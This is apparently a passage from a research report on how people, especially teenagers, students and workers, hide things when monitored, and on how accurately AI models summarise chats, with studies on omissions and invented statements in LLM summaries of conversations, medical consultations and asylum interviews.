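A teenager with a phone can avoid monitoring more easily than the girls at the Wisconsin clinics, whose only option was to stay away. If her mother's report covers only one chatbot, she can take her question to another, or use the first one just for homework. Almost everything known about this kind of avoidance comes from families, schools and workplaces where someone reads messages, tracks phones or watches people work. Summaries of AI chats are too new to have been studied directly, and they may provoke more or less resistance than some of these methods.

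### Parents who pry

Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013), in *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, followed 497 Dutch teenagers, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. Secrecy partly explained this for mothers, as teenagers who felt invaded became more secretive and their mothers then knew less. The researchers couldn't trace the fathers' loss of knowledge to secrecy.

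"Invasion" here means what the teenager feels, whatever the parent actually did. Typical survey items are that parents are "always nosing into my business" or "butt into my private matters". A mother whose daughter doesn't mind her reading a topic report every Sunday could score lower than a mother who asks one question at the wrong moment. In another paper, Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues suggest that parents may not notice they are intruding, because they tend to assume that information about their child belongs to them, or at least to them and the child jointly.

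It is tempting to conclude that a parent who pries less will have a less secretive child. That conclusion is about change within one family, but most of the evidence for it compares different families, and the two can point in opposite directions. Take three invented families over two months:

| Family | Month | Times the parents pried | Things the teenager hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | October | 2 | 2 |
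| Relaxed | November | 1 | 3 |
| Average | October | 5 | 5 |
| Average | November | 4 | 6 |
| Tense | October | 8 | 8 |
| Tense | November | 7 | 9 |

Across all six rows, prying and hiding rise together, with a correlation of 0.92. Parents in the tense family pry most and their child hides most. But within each family the correlation is −1, because in November the parents pried less and the teenager hid more. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because lasting differences between the families, such as how much parents and child trust each other, are much larger than the changes from one month to the next.

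Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, found this pattern in real data. They surveyed 244 pupils from a Dutch high school, aged nearly 14 on average, three times at three-month intervals. They first used the standard method, which mixes lasting differences between teenagers with changes in each one, and got the familiar result. Teenagers who felt that their parents invaded their privacy more were slightly more secretive three months later (a standardised effect of 0.11, where 0 means none).

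The researchers then compared each teenager with their own baseline. Teenagers who generally felt invaded were also generally secretive, with a strong correlation of 0.65 between the baselines. But when teenagers had been more secretive than usual, they felt that their parents pried *less* than usual three months later (effects of −0.39 and −0.27). The estimated links between feeling pried on and later secrecy were also negative, but chance could explain them.

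Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that keeping secrets may help teenagers gain some independence. But it may also lead parents to ask fewer questions, because they see nothing to ask about. If a daughter starts taking her worries somewhere other than Meta AI, her mother will see a few weeks of harmless topics and may relax.

The study can't support much more than that. All the answers came from the teenagers themselves, and a quarter of them missed each of the later surveys. They also reported little secrecy to begin with, averaging about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The three-month interval between surveys is also arbitrary. A daughter might hide more in the week after her mother searches her room but settle down before the next survey.

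*Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents* (Peng, Hawk and Wang, 2023) applied the same method to 289 teenagers in China, surveyed every six months for a year, and got a different result. When these teenagers felt more invaded than usual, they later told their parents less and kept more secrets, but their secrecy didn't affect how invaded they felt afterwards. So the two within-family studies conflict on whether the secrecy or the feeling of invasion comes first. They differ in country and timing, and both are small enough that chance could have played a part. Neither showed that prying makes teenagers more open. For a parent deciding whether to read a report, the evidence ranges from no clear effect on secrecy to a harmful one.

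Ordinary rules seem less likely than prying to make teenagers hide things. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* covered 12 cultural groups, and parents' control at 13 predicted that children would tell them less at 15 in only two of them. McCann, Perra and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, followed 4,937 pupils in Northern Ireland from about 11 to 16. More parental control went with slightly less secrecy, while drinking strongly predicted later secrecy. Some teenagers hide things because they have started doing something their parents would object to, and they would hide it however their parents behaved.

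How parents exert control seems to affect how much teenagers tell them more than how much the parents know or ask. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,215 teenagers in eight countries, including Sweden and Kenya, at ages 13, 15 and 16. Neither parents' questions nor their rules predicted how much the teenagers told them later. But teenagers whose parents used guilt or withdrew affection came to feel overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled told their parents less.

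The researchers had counted a lack of secrecy as part of disclosure. When they counted only what teenagers volunteered, parents' questions predicted *more* disclosure. This modestly supports Meta's advice to parents to use the topic list as a reason to ask, provided the question doesn't sound like an accusation.

### Tracking apps and parental controls

Teenagers accept a good deal of digital monitoring. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026), in *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, surveyed 525 pairs of Dutch parents and teenagers in 2024. They found that 96% of the parents checked an online school portal, 90% looked at their child's bank account and 66% tracked their child's location. About a quarter of the teenagers said location tracking was "not okay", but fewer than 1% rejected all three kinds of tracking. Teenagers whose parents tracked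 them more often were no more anxious or depressed than the others, and didn't feel they had less say over their own lives.

This is the best evidence that parents can monitor a teenager by phone without obvious harm, and it is a useful check on the more negative studies. But Boele and colleagues didn't measure secrecy, so the teenagers may still have been hiding things. They also surveyed the families only once, and families in serious conflict over a tracking app probably wouldn't have signed up together.

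The bigger difficulty is that the parents were tracking grades and locations, which contain nothing the teenager wrote. Boele and colleagues didn't ask about monitoring of phone use, which they think teenagers might regard as more private than money or school. A list of topics from a teenager's chatbot conversations is closer to a diary than to a school portal. A teenager who doesn't mind her mother seeing a 5 in maths may mind her seeing "mental health" on that list.

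Software that blocks or limits what children do has a worse reputation. In their study of what parents want from chatbots, Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier findings that children regularly get round restrictions on phones and websites. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023) reviewed the research on such software in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* and found helpful, harmful and null effects.

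In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) analysed 736 reviews of safety apps, apparently written by children and teenagers, and found that 76% gave the app a single star. Many complained that the apps invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. Contented children rarely review an app that their parents installed, so the 76% doesn't measure how common such anger is, but the complaints do show why some children are angry.

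These findings probably overstate how many people would evade a summary. Almost every child has a motive to get around a time limit, because doing so gives them more time to play. A summary doesn't block any activity, so only people with something they don't want reported have a motive to evade it. There may be fewer of them, but they are the people the observer set up the summary to learn about.

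Parents also tend to begin monitoring after something has gone wrong, which makes it hard to tell what monitoring causes. In some of the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, children were keeping secrets before the monitoring began. One parent searched a child's phone after the child had self-harmed and found a companion app. Others discovered an app and then blocked or deleted it.

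### Pupils under school monitoring

In a survey cited in Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, 88% of American teachers said their school uses software to monitor what pupils do online. This software can scan searches, documents and messages on school devices or accounts. Many schools use it to look for signs of self-harm or violence as well as broken rules.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, has surveyed pupils and teachers about monitoring since 2020. In its report *Hidden Harms* (2022), about half the pupils at schools with monitoring said they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew the school was watching. More than six in ten pupils with a learning difference or disability said the same. According to Education Week (2022), about half also agreed that they kept their real thoughts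 to themselves because someone might be monitoring them online. About 80% said they were more careful.

A school may welcome the 80% figure, since it wants pupils to think before they look for certain things on a school laptop. But it is worrying that half keep their thoughts to themselves and that, as the Center for Democracy & Technology also found, some pupils avoid online resources that could help them. A pupil who won't look up a helpline on a school laptop avoids detection by the school's software but is less likely to get help.

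That statement is flawed because it combines two claims, that pupils hold back and that monitoring is the reason. A boy who would never write about his feelings on a school laptop, monitored or not, might still agree, and so might a girl who just resents the software. It would be fairer to ask pupils at schools with and without monitoring whether they share their thoughts online, and compare the answers. But nearly nine in ten schools use monitoring, so researchers would struggle to find a typical school without it.

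The organisation has since surveyed 1,316 high-school students for *Out of Step* (2025) and 1,030 for a report later that year, *Hand in Hand*, which still says that "Harms to Students Persist". All these surveys covered monitoring in general. A pupil talks at length to a chatbot such as SchoolAI's, so he has more to hold back than one who types a search. But talking also gets him things such as help with an essay, which may keep him using it.

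### Workers who hide what they do

The best evidence that observation makes people hide things comes from a mobile phone factory in southern China, where the floor was open so that managers could see everyone. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, had students take jobs on the assembly lines without the other workers knowing they were researchers. The students found that workers had invented quicker ways to do their jobs and taught them to newcomers, but went back to the official method whenever a manager came near. The workers had done nothing shameful, but they found it easier to hide the new methods than to explain them.

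Bernstein then hung curtains around four of the factory's 32 lines, chosen at random, and compared them with the rest. Over about five months, output behind the curtains rose by 10% to 15%. The workers could still see one another, and the factory could still count the phones they made, but managers could no longer watch them work.

Four lines are a small sample, and workers who get a curtain may also feel that someone has taken an interest in them. But unlike the family studies, this was a field experiment with random assignment, and it measured output instead of asking people how they felt. A full transcript of a programmer's chats with an AI system would show every mistake and stupid question, much as the open floor showed every movement. A summary saying only that the programmer had used the system for testing would hide those details, as the curtain did. On this evidence, a coarse summary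 might let people work more naturally than a full transcript would, though Bernstein compared an open floor with a closed one and did not test anything in between.

Monitoring can also make people behave worse. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) describe two studies in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. Because employers with badly behaved staff might simply monitor them more, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those told they were under surveillance cheated more.

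Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a reduced sense of responsibility. Monitored workers were more likely to feel that whoever was watching them was answerable for what they did. The effect was weaker when workers thought their employer treated them fairly. If the same is true of a student whose teacher reads summaries of his AI chats, he may feel that anything the teacher doesn't object to is allowed.

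People seem more annoyed when software judges them than when a person does. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with nearly 1,200 people. In one, participants thought up ideas for a theme park over a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI" feed monitored them. Partway through, the monitor told them they weren't producing enough ideas. Afterwards, more than 30% of those with the AI monitor criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those with the human one. In a similar experiment, people with the AI monitor also produced fewer ideas.

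This appears to contradict the finding by Gratch and colleagues that people were less afraid of being judged when they thought a machine was interviewing them. The machine in that study listened and responded sympathetically, whereas the one in Schlund and Zitek's study criticised people. Monitoring by summary combines both roles, because a person confides in one piece of software and another writes the report. A pupil could feel at ease with the chatbot and still resent the summary that describes him as "frustrated".

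Workplace monitoring has small average effects when studies are combined. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, which includes stealing, slacking and breaking rules. If workers were split evenly into a better-behaved half and a worse-behaved half, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that 54 or 55 of every 100 monitored workers were in the worse half, compared with 45 or 46 of every 100 unmonitored workers.

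So summaries will probably neither improve people's work nor provoke a revolt. But the average obscures a good deal of variation, because it combines call-centre recordings with keystroke counters, and students in laboratories with employees who depend on their wages. Rule-breaking is also only a rough measure of concealment. Bernstein's workers were hiding something useful, which a measure of bad behaviour might have missed, and the workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* used AI less when others could see, which broke no rules.

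### Who hides, and when

Whether people hide things could depend on whether the monitoring is secret, whether the observer punishes them, whether they think the observer has a right to know, and whether they have somewhere else to go. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

**Secret monitoring.** People can't avoid a report they don't know about, so secret monitoring shouldn't make them hide anything until they find out. Few parents could keep it secret for long. In a follow-up with 271 of the Dutch pairs, Boele and colleagues found that only 4% to 7% of teenagers, depending on what the parents tracked, wrongly believed that nobody was tracking them. When parents and teenagers disagreed about how often the parents monitored, the teenagers often gave the higher figure. A teenager whose parent says nothing may therefore assume more monitoring than there is.

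The effect of discovering secret monitoring is less clear. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) found that workers had better attitudes when employers were open about monitoring. But better attitudes don't necessarily mean less concealment, and openness also tells people what to avoid. A daughter who discovers a secret report will probably hide more than one who knew about it from the start, because she has lost trust as well as privacy, but no study in this group tested this.

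American pupils have reason to fear that monitoring will get them punished or outed. Education Week reports that 78% of teachers whose school used monitoring software said it had helped to identify pupils for discipline, while 54% said it had put pupils in touch with a counsellor, therapist or social worker. In the same survey, 13% of pupils at such schools said that they or someone they knew had been outed as LGBTQ because of the software. (Several pupils may have had the same person in mind, so the share of pupils outed is lower.) Even if a school says it reads summaries only to help, pupils will judge it by what happened to the last person it flagged.

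The factory workers in Bernstein's study also hid things to avoid trouble, even though their shortcuts would have helped their managers. This suggests people hide whatever an observer *might* object to, which can be much more than what would get them punished. That could plausibly explain why pupils avoid helpful websites. A proper test would vary the punishment and keep the monitoring the same, which none of these studies did.

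Several kinds of evidence suggest that people resist monitoring less when they think the watcher has a right to know. The Dutch teenagers accepted checks on their schoolwork and money more readily than on their location, though all three involve a parent looking at a screen. Selçuk and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that teenagers reveal more when questioned if they think their parents have legitimate authority to ask. In Schlund and Zitek's last experiment, people imagined working in a call centre where software or a human monitored their calls. They felt that software took away more of their autonomy than a human would when the purpose was to grade them, but not when it was to help them improve.

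People's acceptance of monitoring can change. Education Week (2023) reports that the share of American high-school students who thought the benefits of monitoring outweighed the risks fell from 63% in the 2021–22 school year to 52% a year later, while parents' support fell from 63% to 55%. One American high-school student told the Center for Democracy & Technology that the school's purpose was "to teach me, not to monitor what I'm doing". Dutch teenagers, by contrast, were more accepting of location tracking in 2024 than a different group had been in 2019. Perhaps tracking that shows parents where to collect their children is easier to defend than software that reports students to the head teacher.

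People who use chatbots have many more ways to escape observation than a pupil on a school laptop, a worker on an assembly line or a girl at a clinic, because they can switch to another product. Teenagers named 14 products in the posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, and a parent's report covers at most one company's products.

### Moving to another account

No study appears to have tracked teenagers or employees moving from a monitored AI account to an unmonitored one. The nearest evidence describes how easily they could move. Most employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey already used free public tools, so an employer who starts summarising chats with the company's assistant gives them a reason to use those tools more, with nothing new to learn. Some employees would lose something by switching, such as the assistant's access to the company's files, but a 15-year-old who wants to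 talk about a quarrel would lose almost nothing.

Some schools have tried to make monitoring harder to escape by extending it to more places. In a second survey cited by Brookings, 42% reported that schools' monitoring of pupils continued off campus, and Chicago's public schools have monitored pupils' social media accounts for "worrisome online behavior". But this wider monitoring also covers parts of pupils' lives that schools have less right to know about, which is one of the conditions that seem to make people hide things.

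If someone stopped using the monitored account entirely, the lack of activity would be visible. But people are more likely to move only what they want to hide. Suppose the daughter sends Meta AI 60 messages a week, and four of them are about hurting herself. If she takes those four to another app, her use of Meta AI falls by less than 7%. Her mother still gets a list with Academics and perhaps relationships on it, and nothing in it suggests that her daughter is troubled.

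Some teenagers confide only in a chatbot, and if monitoring drove them away from it, they might have nobody left to tell. One teenager in Berkane and colleagues' collection wrote, "I don't tell my parents or my friends anything, only ChatGPT", and another had no family to confide in. A third asked, while a chatbot was out of service, how to hold back thoughts of suicide.

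## Checking whether the summary says what was said

Even if the daughter goes on confiding in Meta AI, her mother learns only what the report contains. The software may leave out the question about self-harm, or add something the daughter never typed. Anyone who has both the transcript and the summary can check for these errors in four steps:

1. Read the transcript, without looking at the summary, and list the important facts.
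2. Mark each fact that the summary contains. The share marked is the coverage.
3. Split the summary into single statements and mark each one that the transcript supports. The share marked is the faithfulness.
4. Give each fact a weight according to how much the observer needs to know it, and work out the coverage again using the weights.

The order matters, because someone who reads the summary first will probably list the facts it contains and overlook the others.

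Suppose the mother gets a recap instead of a list of topics, and the conversation contains ten important facts:

| Fact in the conversation | In the summary? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She quarrelled with a friend | Yes | 1 |
| The friend had shown her messages to other people | Yes | 1 |
| She wants to make up | Yes | 1 |
| The chatbot suggested talking to the friend in person | Yes | 1 |
| She has a maths test on Friday | Yes | 1 |
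| She doesn't want to go on the school trip | Yes | 1 |
| She has been sleeping badly | Yes | 3 |
| She asked about hurting herself | No | 10 |
| The chatbot gave her a helpline number | No | 1 |
| She hasn't told anyone how she feels | No | 5 |

The summary has eight statements. Seven give facts marked "yes", and the eighth is that she has already apologised to her friend, which she never said. Coverage is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and faithfulness is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Despite these seemingly respectable scores, the mother would think her daughter had fallen out with a friend and that the worst had passed.

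The weights add up to 25, and the facts in the summary account for only 9, so the weighted coverage is 36%. A summary that consisted only of "She asked about hurting herself" would have an ordinary coverage of 10% and a weighted coverage of 40%, and the mother would be better off with it.

Weights are a matter of judgement, and a maths teacher might choose very different ones. Whoever sets up the monitoring should therefore choose them before seeing any results. They should also count serious omissions separately, because the summary's ordinary coverage would still have been 90% if it had left out only the question about self-harm.

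Some statements are hard to mark as right or wrong. *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice* distinguishes three jobs that AI note-takers combine: recording what the patient said, describing how the patient seemed, and reasoning about a diagnosis. A checker can compare "she asked about sleep" with the transcript, but two careful readers might disagree about "she seems withdrawn", or about whether SchoolAI's sample pupil was "frustrated". Counting such judgements separately is safer than letting them raise or lower the faithfulness score.

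### What models leave out and make up

Researchers have automated much of this procedure to compare AI models. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarise the same 1,800 conversations. The conversations came from six settings, including everyday chat, medical consultations and meetings, and ranged from about a hundred words to more than 20,000.

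Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, listed the important facts in each conversation and then reviewed its own list. The researchers accepted the 26,000 or so facts that it kept. They looked again at the 4,759 it had rejected on review, and restored 1,659. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then compared every summary with the list of facts and with the conversation. These are some of the results, in per cent:

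| Model | Coverage, all settings | Faithfulness, all settings | Faithfulness, everyday chat | Coverage, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 96 | 93 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 96 | 93 | 62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 65 | 93 | 89 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 96 | 94 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 96 | 94 | 28 |

Across all 28 models, faithfulness ranged only from 91% to 96%, while coverage ranged from 42% to 82%. So these models left out important facts much more often than they made things up. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 22 points higher on coverage than its older GPT-4o but was no more faithful. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the best current ones may omit even less. But a company that summarises millions of chats has a reason to use a small, cheap model, and the small ones generally left out more.

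Models that reason at length before they answer also covered more, but were sometimes less faithful. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a coverage of 69% and a faithfulness of 94%, compared with 60% and 95% for the ordinary version.

The meetings averaged about 10,000 tokens, and GPT-4o missed nearly two-thirds of their important facts. The everyday chats averaged about 215 tokens. Models covered them fairly well but made more unsupported statements about them than about any other setting. About one in 14 of GPT-5's statements about everyday chat had no support in the conversation. Of the six settings, everyday chat is probably the most like a teenager's messages.

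These coverage figures may be too high for the reports that parents and teachers get. The researchers told every model to "Summarize the above conversation", with no limit on length, and the summaries averaged about 22 statements each. A two-line recap can include far fewer facts, however good the model. Gemini 3 Pro also mostly determined which facts counted as important. The researchers agreed only fairly well about the rejected facts they judged, with a kappa of 0.60, and a worried parent might judge importance differently.

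The faithfulness figures depend on the judge, DeepSeek. When graduate students marked 120 of the summaries by hand, DeepSeek matched them closely on whether a summary contained a fact. It did less well on whether the conversation supported a statement, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound statements a judge accepts and the share of unsound ones it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Unsound statements are rare, so DeepSeek's mistakes could distort the result. If it wrongly rejected just 2% of sound statements, those rejections would make up more than half of GPT-5's apparent errors.

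A faithfulness of 96% can also be misleading because it applies to single statements. If each of the 22 statements in a summary has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.96²², or about 41%. So roughly six in ten such summaries would contain at least one mistake.

### Summaries of chats with an AI system

The test closest to chatbot monitoring produced a similar figure. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each four to 20 turns long. Trained annotators checked for ten kinds of error and found that 70% of the summaries invented or distorted something and 30% skipped at least one turn entirely. 73% failed the strictest standard, which counts any missing detail as an error, but the researchers call that standard unrealistic because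 a summary has to leave something out.

Several of these errors would matter a lot in a report to a parent. Some summaries credited one speaker with the other's words, so a mother could read that her daughter had brought up pills when the chatbot had. Others put events in the wrong order. In 21% of the summaries, the model stated as fact something a speaker had only said. If a daughter asks about self-harm and pretends the question is for a friend, the summary might report that the friend is hurting herself, and the mother might call the friend's parents.

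The model most often skipped turns in the middle of a conversation and tended to put its own additions at the end, often as a closing comment. Ramnath and colleagues point out that many of the chats opened with greetings, which they didn't count as omissions, and that the model focused heavily on how a conversation ended. A girl who starts with a quarrel, asks about self-harm and then moves on to a film has put the most serious question where this model was most likely to miss it. She may not be trying to hide it, since people often bring up something difficult between two easy subjects.

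The sample is small and covers one model and fairly short chats, so the positions may differ elsewhere. Other models are also poor at catching these errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of at most 68% when judging whether a summary contained an invention or distortion. GPT-5 was better at spotting skipped turns, at 83%, but all four models tested were little better than chance at judging whether a summary had changed the meaning of what someone said.

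DeepSeek's much better result in Zhou and colleagues' study, 87%, came from judging one short statement at a time. Ramnath and colleagues asked about whole sentences and subtler errors, and they suspect that models tolerate changes of meaning that people would object to. A school that uses one AI system to check another's summaries should therefore also have people check a sample.

### Finding what isn't there

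A reader can check a suspicious statement in the summary by looking for it in the transcript. But the summary doesn't show what it left out, so she can find an omission only by reading the whole conversation, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Their software changes one fact in the transcript, for example from "Friday" to "Tuesday", and leaves the summary as it is. It then uses a language model to measure how much less probable the summary's wording has become. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and change little if it doesn't.

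They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair containing the fact and the other omitting it. Rewording a transcript without changing its meaning also affects the probabilities. After the researchers allowed for that, the method ranked a covered fact above an omitted one only 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that omissions are now the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records. Their software learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before AI models were in wide use, then looks for important information missing from a new summary. It takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. That is cheap for a hospital stay, but even 3 cents is about 60 times what Clio's developers paid to process a conversation, though a chat is much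 shorter than a medical record. Similar software for families would have to learn what matters in some other way, because there is no archive of parents' summaries of their children's chats.

Checking conversations at random won't show how well summaries cover rare but serious facts. If one conversation in 200 mentions self-harm, a teacher who reads 200 will find about one. She can learn very little from that one case about whether summaries will include other mentions of self-harm.

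It would be better to write test conversations. A tester could put the same mention of self-harm at the beginning, middle or end of a long chat about homework, word it plainly in some versions and indirectly in others, and count how often the summary includes it. This would take many tests, because even if the summaries omitted nothing in 60 of them, the true omission rate could still be as high as 5%. A school can run these tests itself or ask the supplier for results. A parent who sees only a list of topics has no transcript to compare it with, and depends on the company to run the tests.

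### Doctors' notes

In medicine, expert readers can judge which errors matter. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes on 25 mock consultations with a family doctor. Their 18 experiments, with different instructions or procedures, produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as serious if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

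| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Share of these that were serious | 44% | 17% |
| Serious errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages in the first row aren't comparable, because one is a share of the note and the other a share of the conversation. Most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so an omission rate of 3.45% doesn't mean the notes covered 96.55% of the important facts. Serious omissions outnumbered serious inventions by more than three to one, because there were so many more omissions overall. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invention was more likely than an omission to be serious.

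About three in ten of the inventions were negations, which often contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Such an error could be especially harmful in a report on a teenager, because most parents who read "she said she had no thoughts of hurting herself" would not ask her about it.

The instructions greatly affected the number of errors, even with the same model and consultations. One revision told the model, among other things, to record important negative answers and to write "unknown" where information was missing. It cut serious inventions from four to one and serious omissions from 24 to ten. When the model had to list facts before writing the note, serious inventions rose from four to 25 and serious omissions from 24 to 47. Clio also extracts information before condensing it, so an observer shouldn't assume that more steps make a system more accurate.

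Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best notes had fewer errors than doctors' own notes, which averaged one error and four omissions each in an earlier study. The result could be worse on new consultations, because they kept revising the instructions and testing them on the same 25. Most of the team also worked for Tortus AI, according to a preprint of the study, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (2024), and some of the instructions came from the company's product.

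Other researchers have reported far more inventions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%, with Asgari's figure at the bottom. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports on a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which people wrote better notes than AI scribes did.

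A more complete note may not lead to more help. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes from 20,302 annual check-ups. An AI scribe wrote 5,076 of them. The rest came from visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits before the clinics introduced scribes. The researchers matched the groups on patients' social background and health.

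Notes written by AI scribes listed more psychiatric symptoms than other notes, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (2026). But visits with an AI scribe led less often to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a referral to mental health care (14%, compared with 17% of other visits). One explanation the researchers offer is that doctors become less active when software writes the note, much as pilots lost some of their skill after the introduction of autopilot.

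There are less worrying explanations. The patients may have differed in ways that the matching missed. The software may also have recorded symptoms mentioned in passing that a doctor would have left out as unimportant, which would lengthen the list without giving anyone a reason to prescribe. And nobody knows whether 17% was the right figure, since only 5% of the patients had moderate to severe depression according to a questionnaire. Still, a school that judges its summaries only by coverage and faithfulness could miss a problem of this kind, so it would also need to know whether teachers act on what they read.

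### Social care and asylum claims

Social workers write reports that can affect whether a family stays together, and many in Britain now use AI to draft them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, published a study of these tools in February 2026. It consulted 39 social workers at 17 local authorities, and most were enthusiastic because the tools saved time. But one said a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had "at no point" talked about it, according to BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The social worker caught the mistake before it went into the case notes.

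The thirty-nine interviews show that catching such mistakes depends heavily on the reader, though they can't show how common the mistakes are. *Scribe and prejudice* reports that in Parker (2026) some social workers spent a few minutes checking the AI's work and others spent hours. The institute also found that some were less aware of the risks, according to an extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. The government's November 2026 guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, isn't binding.

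Even a careful reader can miss a bias that shows only across many summaries. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes research in which AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The summaries more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. Every sentence in such a summary might still pass a check for faithfulness. Nobody seems to have tested whether software describes a girl's distress more mildly than a boy's, but a school could find out by summarising a set of conversations, then swapping the names and pronouns and summarising them again.

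A British government trial shows how testing summaries can differ from using them every day. In 2024 the Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Its specialists read every summary before passing it on. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that they removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and the quality of their decisions seemed unaffected. But these results apply only to summaries that had passed the specialists' check.

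All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries from then until July and found a higher error rate than in the trial. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but its findings come from ministers' answers and official responses to information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports 45 failures in 203 summaries, or 22%. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so a "failure" may not mean the same as it did in the trial.

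The Open Rights Group also found that the tool runs on GPT-4o, which covered only 37% of the important facts in the long meetings that Zhou and colleagues studied. The Home Office's instructions to the model may well improve on that, but the Home Office has refused to release them.

Some caseworkers in the trial saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. Adding references would make invented details much quicker to find, since the reader could go straight to the passage. References would help little in finding omissions, because the software can't give a reference for a fact it left out.

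### How mistakes affect what people hide

No study has tested whether errors in summaries lead people to hide things, so the links that follow are inferences.

An invented claim can lead to a confrontation that the monitored person did nothing to deserve. If the summary falsely reports that the daughter has been skipping school, her mother may get angry or try to make her feel guilty. Earlier studies found that teenagers tell less to parents who use guilt, and the daughter would also learn that choosing her words carefully doesn't protect her. Someone accused of something she never wrote has more reason to leave for another app than someone embarrassed by an accurate summary, who can stay in the chat and say less.

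An omission can reassure an observer who ought to be worried. A mother who reads a page about the quarrel may think she knows what is wrong and stop asking. Her daughter may assume that her mother has read about the self-harm and decided to say nothing. That could hurt the daughter more than if there were no summary at all, and might make her less willing to bring it up in person. She can avoid this misunderstanding only if she can see what her mother sees, as teenagers can with Meta's list of topics.

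Guarded or indirect speech is probably harder to summarise than plain speech. Clio's developers and most of the Toronto doctors mentioned such problems. In Ramnath and colleagues' study, the errors that changed meaning include misread idioms and ambiguous phrases. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, write that AI scribes leave out small talk by design, though doctors have always done so too. If a patient mentions his drinking only as a joke on the way out, it may therefore never reach his record.

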